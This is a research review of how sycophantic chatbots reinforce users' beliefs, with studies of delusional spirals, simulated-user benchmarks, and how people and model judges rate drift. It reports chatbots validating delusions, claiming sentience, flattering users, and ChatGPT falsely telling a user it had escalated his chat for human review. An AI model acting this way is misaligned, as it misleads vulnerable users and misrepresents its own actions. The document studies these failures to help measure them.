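Chandra and colleagues also tested a warned user, who knows that the chatbot may flatter her and estimates how much from its replies. Spirals became much rarer, though they stayed above the impartial baseline at many values of π. Selective truths were harder for her to detect than inventions. The remaining risk is small because this user is calibrated when results are averaged over the degrees of flattery she considers possible. On that average, she is wrong at most 1% of the time when she reaches 99% confidence.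 Since she starts at even odds, at most about 1% of conversations about a false claim can end in a spiral, again on average. The large effects come from the unwarned user, whose reasoning is perfect except that it starts from one false premise.

The user in this model can't get evidence elsewhere, such as by checking a fact or asking a friend. The chatbot has no memory and its choice depends only on the user's latest opinion, so its own earlier messages don't directly affect it. For real models, the paper suggests a π of 50 to 70%, a figure from SycEval, the test that counted any change of answer after a rebuttal as sycophancy.

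Whether the martingale test detects such a loop depends on how the chatbot flatters the user. Suppose she is 80% confident in a claim and expects 60% of messages to support it if it is true and 40% if it is false. She then expects 56% of messages to support it overall (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). A chatbot that always invents support delivers 80%, so her confidence rises predictably and the test detects the drift. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a milder kind of flattery, in which the chatbot generates examples as if the user's stated hypothesis were true. That chatbot delivers exactly the 56% she expects. Her confidence in any fixed hypothesis then has no predictable direction, so both the martingale and movement tests pass. Individual users still grow certain of hypotheses that the original evidence never singled out, and only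 a comparison with the truth reveals this.

### What happens to people's certainty

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction by asking 557 people to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and then got the next sequence from a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. The chatbot had different instructions for each of five groups.

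| What the chatbot did | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random even sequences, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the user's thinking | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Followed no special instructions | 5.9% |

Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 has learned very little, but the sequence feels like confirmation. The ordinary chatbot suppressed discovery and inflated confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic ones. The difference from random sequences was large, but the difference between fitting and contradicting sequences, which better isolates selective confirmation, was not statistically significant.

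The confidence ratings need careful interpretation because people rated whatever guess they held at the time, and confidence in a leading guess can rise for good reasons. Dropout rates also differed, with 16.1% of the random-sequence group giving no final rating, against 1.8% of the group whose sequences fitted their guesses. If the people who left were the confused ones, the random group's measured average confidence would be too high, and the true difference between the groups would be larger than the measured one.

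In a much bigger experiment, however, chatting with a sycophantic AI brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as dividing an investment or forecasting a share price. Participants first indicated which way they leaned, then some chatted with an AI and others decided without one. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet the gap between people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who chatted. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% had expected the gap to widen.

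Participants became more confident that they had made the best decision, even though many had moved away from their first leaning. Measuring only confidence would have made this look like entrenchment. Some of the confidence was justified, because accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI even more sycophantic, participants' choices converged less, but they did not end up further apart than without any chat.

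The chatbot could give users more new information in the decision tasks than in the number game. In the number game it was the only source of evidence, and users learned almost nothing from a sequence that fit their guess. In the decision tasks, even a slanted reply could contain a fact or calculation that the participant lacked, and convergence was stronger when the AI stated more objective facts. The bakery owner's case is probably closer to the number game, because the model has no information about her street beyond what she typed.

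Starting beliefs matter too. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) scored participants' beliefs by confidence and correctness together, so that a firmly held wrong belief gets a large negative score and a firmly held correct one gets a large positive score. A chatbot with low sycophancy turned more wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones than a highly sycophantic chatbot did. When a chatbot harms a user by leaving a wrong belief uncorrected, a researcher looking only for rising confidence would miss it.

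Comparing confidence before and after a conversation also requires a control group. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), people's confidence shifted after they talked to other people as well as after they talked to bots, and reading a paragraph had about as much effect as a conversation. The no-chat group in Conlon and Schwardmann's design addresses part of this problem. Adding a group that reads the same facts in a plain list would address more of it, by helping to separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the conversation.

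In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. Belief rose when the model argued for the theory and fell when it argued against it, and later corrections reversed the rise. The experiment shows that deliberate persuasion can change users' beliefs, but it leaves open how often ordinary agreement does so when user and model reinforce each other and nobody has chosen the outcome in advance.

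### Transcripts of real spirals

The most serious cases appear in the chat logs of people who developed delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group. The team wrote 28 codes, such as "chatbot claims to be sentient" or "user endorses a delusion", and used a Gemini model to apply them to every message. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%.

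More than 70% of chatbot messages received at least one of six sycophancy codes. But one of those codes is for showing understanding by summarising what the user has just written, which good listeners also do, and it applied to 36.3% of chatbot messages. Without the same codes applied to ordinary chats, nobody can tell how much of the 70% is specific to spirals.

The logs cover 4,761 conversations, or about 250 per user, and the median conversation has only 14 messages. Much of the escalation must therefore have happened between conversations. Users carry their beliefs from one chat into the next, and one participant also pasted the same ritual message into many conversations to restore the chatbot's personality. A drift measure that resets with each new chat would miss this.

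Mehta's team, which overlaps with Moore's, used nearly the same messages to estimate the strength of the four pathways. A classifier marked each message as endorsing a delusion or not. The statistical model then predicts the next message from the earlier ones:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + the sum, over pathways, of β × z

Here *z* is a weighted sum of the earlier delusional messages along one pathway, with older messages given less weight, and β is the strength of that pathway. The half-life is the number of turns after which a message has lost half its influence.

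| Pathway | Half-life (turns) | Average push (log-odds) | Equivalent change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.46 | 0.24 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.81 | 0.38 | × 1.5 |
| User to own later messages | 2.40 | 0.39 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 2.52 | 1.09 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded almost immediately. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect over time. When the researchers removed the pathway from chatbot to user, the statistical model fitted the data significantly worse. They take this as support for the view that the user and chatbot influence each other, rather than the chatbot simply echoing the user.

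This evidence concerns order in time, and Mehta and colleagues say it doesn't establish cause. In a long stretch about faster-than-light travel, both sides would produce delusional messages even if neither influenced the other, because the topic persists. The classifier may also add to the pattern, because it read each message together with the three before it, so a delusional message may have affected the label of the next. Other causes don't appear in transcripts. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) lists existing psychiatric disorders, stimulant use, isolation and lost sleep among the circumstances of documented cases, but also includes cases in people with no psychiatric history.

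The labels also record what a message contains but not how strongly its writer believes it. A user who repeats a theory every day gets the same label whether she is 60% or 99% sure. The data therefore show that delusional content persisted, but the rise in conviction is inferred from how the cases ended.

Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, examined one conversation of more than a million words between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who came to believe over nearly a month that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety classifiers, which assess individual messages, repeatedly flag what ChatGPT wrote to Brooks. This shows that software can detect the model's part in mutual reinforcement from the text alone. However, a count of flags doesn't measure drift because it doesn't show whether the replies got worse over time.

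When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him it had escalated the conversation for human review. Adler also found that ChatGPT has no such function and can't detect whether any automatic system has flagged a chat, which is a good reason not to ask the chatbot itself.

### Simulated users

Researchers have a second model play the user, because it would be unethical to lead real people into delusion. Spiral-Bench, a test by Sam Paech, runs 30 conversations of 20 turns each in which the model Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker". According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, early safety scores ranged from over 86 points for GPT-5 and o3 to 22.4 for DeepSeek-R1-0528, all 2025 models.

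Such rankings depend on who plays the user and how. Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but well in Tim Hua's *AI induced psychosis*, which used different characters. Results also depend on how the model is accessed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 conversation openings through ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, using both the public chat website and the API that most benchmarks use. Two people and a model graded every turn of the resulting 56 conversations, each 20 turns long. ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than 4o, but the website and the API gave very different results. Even the same model accessed through the same interface scored differently two months later. An API test may therefore be a poor guide to what a person on the website would experience.

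Matched conversations can show whether an intervention slows this mutual reinforcement. In a 2026 workshop pilot (*Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*), Liu, Zheng and colleagues wrote nine user personas and ran each through a twelve-turn conversation under each of three policies: periodic reminders to stay grounded, a single safety instruction at the start, and no intervention. Model judges scored how far each of the 27 conversations endorsed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Periodic reminders lowered the score by 0.55 compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). The single instruction did about as well, with a score only 0.03 away from that of periodic reminders.

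The effect is quite consistent for such a small study. With nine personas, there are 512 ways to flip the signs of the differences, and the reported p-value of 0.0078 means that only four give a result as extreme. However, the judges may have been able to tell which policy they were scoring. The team removed the interventions from the transcripts, but a classifier still identified the policy from the assistant's style in 15 of 27 conversations, compared with nine expected by chance. Each conversation received only one overall score, so the pilot can't show whether reminders kept the level from rising or lowered it from the first turn.

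Longer conversations don't always increase drift. 404 Media describes tests of five models in which the safer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, grew more cautious the longer a chat with a delusional user went on. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a study in which a user kept repeating the same false statement. Seven models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, and some of them alternated unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. Scoring only the last turn could catch such a model doing either, which is another reason to score every turn.

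*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) matches simulated users who are in distress with others who are both distressed and delusional. A model might respond well to distress but badly to delusion, and if every simulated user had both, researchers couldn't tell which one the model had trouble with.

None of these tests measures the user's belief. The seeker is a simulated user instructed to trust easily, so if its messages express more conviction over time, that may only reflect its role. A confidence score taken from it would mostly measure the same thing. Simulated users are still useful for testing the model's half of the loop under identical pressure.

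### The same claim outside its conversation

A model might affirm a false claim because it lacks the knowledge to reject it. A researcher can check this by asking about the claim in a fresh conversation. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, did this with Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen, using simulated users adapted from Hua's. In isolation, the models correctly criticized claims they had affirmed in conversation, so they had the relevant knowledge, but something about the conversation kept them from using it.

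Luthra also tried to break the loop midway. He told the model at the fourth turn to be honest, told it that its engagement had made the user more confident, or had it assess its own behaviour. Each intervention produced explicit pushback, but when the simulated user went back to the earlier theme, the models were endorsing the claims again a few turns later. Measuring only the first reply after the correction would therefore have made the intervention look successful.

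His best explanation is that the model builds on its own earlier validating replies, and that one short correction can't outweigh them. Luthra stresses that he hasn't tested this. It does fit the strong self-influence in Mehta's transcripts, and the experiment in which Gemma dropped its excess confidence once it could no longer see its first answer. But most of Luthra's interventions ran on Haiku 5.5 alone, and the self-assessment ratings are the model's own reports. (The post's sentence about fading corrections names Haiku 4.5 instead, which may be a slip.)

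Moving a claim from the conversation to a fresh prompt also changes more than the history. The new prompt may not involve a person who cares about the claim, and it may ask the model to evaluate the claim when the user in the conversation wanted help with the next step. Luthra found that models scrutinised claims more when the other party was an AI agent than when it was a human, so who appears to be speaking could explain part of the gap. Stating the user's seniority and removing the emotional content had no clear effect, though he tried each on only one model with a small sample.

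A more precise test would change only the model's replies, as in the reference conversations with replaced histories. The bakery owner's three increasingly confident messages about prices would stay, neutral replies would replace the model's agreement, and the model would be asked again what drove her customers away. If it still answered that prices did, her messages alone would be enough to lead it to that answer.

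### Who is missing from the data

Moore and colleagues' logs come from people who came to harm, recognised it and were willing to share months of private messages. The team also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so all 19 users had delusional conversations and the sample can't show how common such conversations are. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, the support organisation that supplied some of Moore and colleagues' logs. That count can't give a rate either, because it comes without a total number of users and leaves out anyone who never came forward.

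Selection also makes it hard to say which messages are dangerous. Suppose 70% of chatbot messages in harmful conversations are sycophantic, and 60% in ordinary ones. Sycophancy would then be common in the harmful logs but would do little to distinguish them from ordinary ones. The 60% figure is invented, because no one has applied the same codes to a random sample of long, ordinary chats. But there is reason to think the true figure isn't small, because Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 of their tasks, with participants who were simply making decisions.

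Those participants are the closest match in the literature to the bakery owner, who has a mild hunch and a practical question. But they talked to the AI about one decision and then moved on to the next, while she might come back to hers every evening for a month.

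## How do people and model judges rate drift, and how far do they agree?

Someone who has only a saved transcript can't ask the model for its confidence at each turn, so they have to judge from the text whether the replies became more confident than the evidence justified. This is slower than a confidence readout, but it adds an outside estimate of how much confidence was justified. The reader can be a person or a *model judge*, a language model that scores conversations against written criteria. A score from either means little unless other competent readers would give the same transcript roughly the same score.

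### A protocol from start to finish

A rater can score one reply, compare two replies, or score a whole conversation, although one overall score can't show when drift began.

Agreement between people and a model judge can also depend on whether it is measured per reply or per conversation. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* (Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), people and a model judge checked simulated advice to patients. For Mistral Large, people marked 68% of replies as correct and the judge 62%. But people found only 18% of its dialogues free of errors, while the judge found 60%. The 60% may be a mistake, because it would mean that all 477 replies the judge rejected fell in 100 dialogues and made up about 95% of the replies there. Even so, a study that reports results per conversation should also check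 agreement per conversation.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) is a good example to follow for the remaining steps. It compares the ratings of six clinicians with those of VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. VERA-MH doesn't measure drift, but the clinicians read whole conversations of at most 20 turns or 4,000 words.

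The clinicians trained with the scoring guide until they applied it in similar ways. Three of them then rated each of 90 conversations independently, without knowing which chatbot was in it. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, and the most serious problem they ticked determined the rating. After every 30 conversations, the researchers recalculated agreement to check whether the raters' standards were drifting, and gave them general feedback.

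All three clinicians agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings, and two of the three agreed on another 113. The majority rating was the reference, except in the one three-way split, where the psychologist's rating was the reference.

The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports an earlier trial in which clinicians gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on what they were rating. The later study had a revised guide, different conversations and different raters, so we can't tell which change improved agreement most.

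Practice items help reveal unclear instructions. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of people working with coding agents, two annotators revised their instructions until they agreed on every label for ten items. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), which studies replies to health misinformation, three raters practised on ten examples, rated the rest separately, and then discussed their largest disagreements with an expert. Agreement after such a discussion is weak evidence that the scale is reliable, so the published agreement figure should come from new items and from ratings given before the raters discussed them.

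### A five-point scale, as an illustration

The scale below is an invented example for rating a reply's certainty compared with the evidence so far. Nobody has validated it.

| Score | Written anchor | Example from the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treats as open something the evidence has settled | The owner says the competitor never opened, and the model still lists it as a cause |
| 2 | Is more hesitant than the evidence requires | The roadworks ended without bringing anyone back, and the model still ranks all three causes equally |
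| 3 | Is as certain as the evidence allows | "Any of these could be the main cause" |
| 4 | Leans too far toward one answer but mentions others | "Prices are the likely main cause, though the roadworks may have contributed" |
| 5 | States as settled something the evidence leaves open | "The March price rise drove your customers away" |

Because the scale compares certainty with the evidence, a model that becomes more certain as good evidence arrives stays at 3. Drift toward overconfidence appears as rising scores, such as 3, 4, 4, 5, 5.

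Premature closure can occur without overconfidence, so it needs its own yes-or-no question, such as "Does the reply drop a reasonable alternative without giving a reason?" Having raters list the open alternatives before they read the reply would also help, so that a fluent explanation doesn't influence which ones they consider reasonable.

More points on the scale make agreement harder. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. On those turns, a model judge matched their score 63% of the time with a graded scale and 93% of the time with a yes-or-no question. Part of the improvement comes simply from having fewer options, which leaves less room to differ. A yes-or-no question would also miss a move from 4 to 5 on the graded scale.

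### What the rater should see

Raters who know how a conversation ends may judge its earlier turns by hindsight. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites experiments, going back to Fischhoff's in 1975, in which people who had learned an outcome overestimated how probable it had been. A rater who has read the model's final summary in the bakery conversation may see "the likely main cause" at the second turn as the start of the drift, even though the user had asked where to look first. If the rater knows that prices were to blame, a confidence of 0.95 may look like good judgement.

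*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes one precaution. Its analysts scored chatbot answers themselves before looking at other people's evaluations, specifically to avoid hindsight.

Scoring each turn before reading the next also avoids hindsight, but raters may then get used to the drift. Each reply is only slightly more confident than the last, and a rater who compares it with the last one instead of with the evidence will find nothing wrong. Researchers can prevent this by showing raters two replies from different turns in random order and asking which is more confident. This would show that the fifth reply is more confident than the first, but raters who haven't seen the messages in between can't tell whether the owner gave a good reason for the change.

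A better compromise is to cut each conversation at a randomly chosen turn and show everything up to that point. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) presented recorded exchanges this way. If each rater sees a conversation only once, neither its ending nor the rater's own earlier scores can influence the result. This method requires more reading. To score each turn of the five-turn bakery conversation once, raters read 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 turns in total, three times as many as one person reading straight through.

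Showing raters only the last few messages takes less reading but can hide the problem. Mehta and colleagues showed the three preceding messages, which may be enough to recognise a delusion. For the bakery model's final reply, those three would be the request for a plan, the plan and the request for a summary. None of them mentions the competitor or the roadworks, so a rater could reasonably conclude that nothing was missing.

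Raters also need to know which alternatives were reasonable. In the colonoscopy study, the written instructions answered most questions, and a layperson did nearly as well as the medical raters, though the layperson made one factual error about gummy bears. Rating a diagnosis takes more medical knowledge, because a rater who has never heard of a disease can't notice that it's missing from the list. For the bakery, the right expert might be someone who has run a shop.

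### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two people read 100 replies and mark whether each shows premature closure. Both say yes to 20 and no to 60. They split on the other 20, with each of them saying yes to 10. They agree on 80%, but they would agree on many replies even if they answered at random. Each says yes 30% of the time, so chance agreement is

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58

*Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters achieved:

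κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Kappa becomes hard to interpret when a fault is rare, as drift may be in ordinary conversations. If two raters judge 100 replies, both answer yes to 5 and no to 85, and each alone answers yes to 5 of the other 10, they agree on 90%. But chance agreement is 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44. *Gwet's AC1*, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.88 for the same answers. Kaumenova and colleagues switched to AC1 because most of the replies in their data were correct, and got 0.74 among the medical raters. Because AC1 can be high when kappa is mediocre, a report should include the full table of yes and no answers.

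*Krippendorff's alpha* is preferable when there are more than two raters, when not everyone rates every item, or when the scale has an order. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

On a five-point scale, researchers can weight each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so 1 against 5 counts sixteen times as much as 4 against 5. Bentley and colleagues chose alpha because they had several raters who used some categories much more than others. The clinicians reached an alpha of 0.77, above the team's reliability threshold of 0.70.

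Raw agreement and kappa should also cover the same items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 model judges with people who chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. The best judge had 85% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.51, and the paper attributes the gap to chance agreement. But if the three choices are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The raw figure leaves out the items that people called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining gap between 0.77 and 0.51.

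### Where physicians disagree

In HealthBench, the health dataset from Handler and colleagues' tests, physicians wrote the criteria. Each one describes one thing a reply should or shouldn't do, and the grader only marks whether the reply meets it. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points toward the total score, so one serious fault can cancel out several strengths.

To check how reliable such grading is, HealthBench also collected physicians' judgements on 34 of these criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, from 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. About 77% of all judgements were "met", so two people guessing at that rate would disagree about 35.4% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). By this rough calculation, agreement beyond chance was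 only about 0.36 (1 − 0.225/0.354).

The model grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The usual measure of agreement is the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that are flagged). GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, averaged over "met" and "not met". The paper also reports agreement of 55% to 75%, both between GPT-4.1 and physicians and among physicians. These figures are probably F1 scores too, since physicians gave the same answer in 77.5% of cases, which is above that range.

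Physicians disagreed most often on criteria about seeking more context (30.0% of cases) and least often on criteria about hedging (19.2%). They disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, but on only 13.4% of cases in which medical knowledge itself was uncertain, about the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Premature closure occurs when the model could have asked for more information, and physicians disagreed more often about such cases, so we should expect relatively low agreement in studies of it.

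Borgohain and Mariathas also report that 82% of the variation in the judgements was not explained by the physician or the criterion, and they treat this mostly as disagreement over specific cases. But their statistical model had no term for the case itself, so the 82% also includes real differences between replies that physicians agreed about. Having more than two physicians judge each case, and some of them judge it twice, would help separate these differences from disagreement.

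### How people read confident and hedged wording

Readers have to judge a model's confidence from its words. Poelitz and colleagues tested how 210 people interpret a model's messages in a puzzle game, where a person describes a piece and an AI model picks it from a set of similar ones. Participants who saw only the model's usual message accepted 78% of its wrong moves and did no better than chance at telling right moves from wrong ones. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about the wrong moves, participants accepted 36% of wrong moves and still accepted 74% of right ones.

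The researchers knew which moves were wrong and hedged only those. In real use, a model has to rely on its own uncertainty estimates. When the hedges followed the model's reported uncertainty, which barely distinguished right moves from wrong ones, participants deferred to them whether or not the doubt was warranted, and their decisions did not improve.

Confident wording has the opposite effect, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds this overreliance in more than one language. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a model's hedges often don't reflect its internal certainty and may not mean what people expect.

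Raters in a drift study may also read the same reply differently. If the bakery model writes "it is worth noting that other factors may play a role" and then plans only for prices, one rater may score the sentence and another the plan. The rating instructions should specify which counts. They should also include sample phrases for each score, because two people may interpret "likely" quite differently.

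### How well model judges match people

A model judge can score thousands of turns that nobody has time to read. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools over several turns, shows that the task matters. Its judge agreed with people fairly well on whether the agent had completed the task, but less well on the quality of the dialogue. Other recent studies of conversations report the following:

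| Study | What was rated | Agreement among people | Judge compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | Safety of a whole conversation | α 0.77 | α 0.81 |
| *Ask or Answer* | Replies to health misinformation | Scott's π 0.63 to 0.78 | Rank correlation 0.72 |
| *ToolTurns* | Task success, then dialogue quality | Not given here | κ 0.68, then 0.53 |
| Mehta and colleagues | Delusional content in chatbot messages | Fleiss's κ 0.60 | Precision 0.75, recall 0.82 |
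| Kaumenova and colleagues | Errors in single replies | AC1 0.74 | F1 0.57 |

Scott's π and Fleiss's κ, like Cohen's kappa, measure agreement beyond chance. The statistics differ, so the rows don't form a ranking, and none of these studies rated drift itself.

Comparing Bentley's judge with the clinicians' majority vote favours the judge, because a majority vote removes much of the individual variation. On this comparison, the judge seems to agree with clinicians better than they agree with each other. The counts of unanimous and split ratings imply that two clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time, while a single clinician matched the majority 91% of the time. The second figure is somewhat inflated because that clinician's own vote helped to form the majority. A fairer test compares the judge with one clinician at a time.

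The best judge in the colonoscopy study, DeepSeek-R1, classified 86% of the 252 replies correctly. Its precision and recall imply that about 40 replies contained errors, so a judge that called every reply correct would have scored 84%. DeepSeek-R1 found about 23 of the 40 incorrect replies and wrongly flagged about 18 correct ones. A drift judge could easily have high accuracy and still miss much of the drift, because most turns in most conversations are probably fine.

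### Which flaws a judge overlooks

In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 judges on flaws close to premature closure. Each judge compared pairs of conversations about the same document, with a flaw in just one turn of one conversation. To get credit, a judge had to name the worse conversation, the turn and the kind of flaw. Two of the seven kinds were inventing a confident answer that the document didn't support and choosing one reading of an ambiguous question without asking.

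The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reported each kind of flaw about as often as it occurred. Weak judges labelled far too many conversations as evasive, a category that includes hedging around the main point. They under-reported failures to ask questions by up to about 15 percentage points. The seven flaws were roughly equally common, so a gap that large means they hardly ever detected this one. A weak judge in a drift study could therefore penalise cautious early replies and pass overconfident later ones.

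GPT-5.5 ranked second as a judge of these conversations, which it also wrote and checked. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. A likely explanation is that a judge detects a flaw more easily when its criteria for that flaw match the writer's. The paper calls the effect self-preference, but the same model wrote both conversations in each pair, so a judge's preference for its own style can't explain which one it chose. A model judging its own transcripts may also miss the same flaws it missed when writing them, which is a good reason to use a judge from another company.

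Every flaw in RankJudge is confined to a single turn. Gradual drift may have no single flawed turn, which is why the bakery conversation is hard to judge. A useful new benchmark would spread one unjustified rise in certainty over several replies and test whether judges can still find it.

### Tone, confidence and length

Several studies show that model judges mark down hedged answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they were correct. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers without these phrases, but only 47.8% with them. The 70B version's acceptance rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and human judges rated the answers by correctness. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a Llama 70B model graded confident and hedged job interview answers with the same technical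 content. It praised five confident answers for exceptional ability or deep understanding, but credited none of the hedged ones with clear understanding.

If the judge in a drift study is biased toward confident text, the bakery model's quality scores would rise as its hedges disappeared, even though its replies were getting worse. Scores on a certainty scale, however, should change with the wording. Researchers can check this by adding and removing hedges in the same reply and confirming that the certainty score changes while the factual correctness score doesn't.

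These judges are old, and newer ones have improved in some respects. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two from 2024. They made an irrelevant change to a pair of answers and subtracted the verdicts that change anyway when the judge sees the same prompt twice:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the irrelevant cue − share changed by repetition

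For the 2026 judges, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond those that changed when the same comparison was repeated. For the two older judges, the figures were 37 and 21. Padding an answer with extra words now counted against it, but an emotional tone or an invented citation still swayed the new judges. The effect of tone is worrying for transcripts in which a user and chatbot reinforce each other's beliefs, because these may grow more emotional as the beliefs harden. However, rewriting the answers may also have made them less clear, and the tests covered neither hedging nor whole conversations.

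A consistent judge can still be biased. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992, but chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, when an unbiased judge would have chosen it half the time. A judge rating drift could be just as consistent while giving later turns higher scores simply because they come later.

### Long sessions and hidden conditions

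Having a judge score all the turns in one session saves money, but its earlier verdicts may affect its later ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested this effect on 12 models that answered yes-or-no questions about code, comments and meals. After a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers, the next verdict shifted by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. The paper describes a pull toward the earlier verdicts, but the average shift is negative, which by the paper's own formula would mean a push away from them. A shift in either direction could flatten a real trend or create a false one. Temkit's remedy, a fresh session for every item, works in both cases.

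Long transcripts are also hard for people. During practice, Bentley's clinicians were less consistent when rating chatbots that wrote longer replies with more parts. Few studies have tested how well current judges detect a slow change across a hundred turns. Researchers can test a judge by planting known changes in long conversations and counting how many it finds.

The judge shouldn't know which conversations received the treatment, what the study expects, or what earlier raters said. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied how a judge's ratings change when it sees earlier scores or a label marking the text as revised. In the case where it tested remedies, neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect, so withholding the information is safer than telling the judge to ignore it.

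Some clues remain in the text. In the workshop pilot on grounding reminders, the assistant's style often revealed the policy. A transcript's length also shows how late the turn is, and a judge biased against long conversations may rate them as having drifted more. Researchers can lengthen some of the early excerpts with placebo turns, then ask the judge to guess each excerpt's condition and original turn. If the guesses are accurate, the blinding has failed, and bias may have affected the drift scores.

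## How is a gradual trend told from noise, and when should an alarm be raised?

Confidence readings and judges' scores vary from turn to turn even when nothing has changed. If a model's confidence reads 0.62, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.64 over four turns, it may be rising slowly or just fluctuating. A researcher with many finished conversations can check by fitting a trend to all of them. Someone who wants to intervene during a conversation needs a rule for when to raise an alarm, and must decide how many false alarms to accept.

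### Comparing the first turn with the last

The simplest test subtracts the first reading from the last and ignores the readings in between. If each reading has a random error of about 0.05, this difference has an error of about 0.07. Over 20 turns, a straight line fitted to all the readings estimates the same change with an error of about 0.04. Over five turns, the line is only slightly more accurate than the difference (0.063 against 0.071), so a study of short conversations needs many of them.

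The last turn may also be an unusual kind of reply, like the summary in the bakery conversation.

Two readings can't show the shape of a change either. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), models played a student with ADHD in 28-turn conversations, and model judges rated the symptoms after every four turns. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 54. A line with a bend at the second rating fitted the scores much better than a straight one. After the bend, the score fell by about 2.4 points per rating, so it must have fallen by about 8 points between the first two ratings. Dongre and colleagues found that models' departure from the user's goals levels off instead of growing steadily. A straight line fitted to a long conversation would make this kind of early drift look slow.

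### A starting level and a slope for each conversation

A better model lets every conversation start at its own level and change at its own rate:

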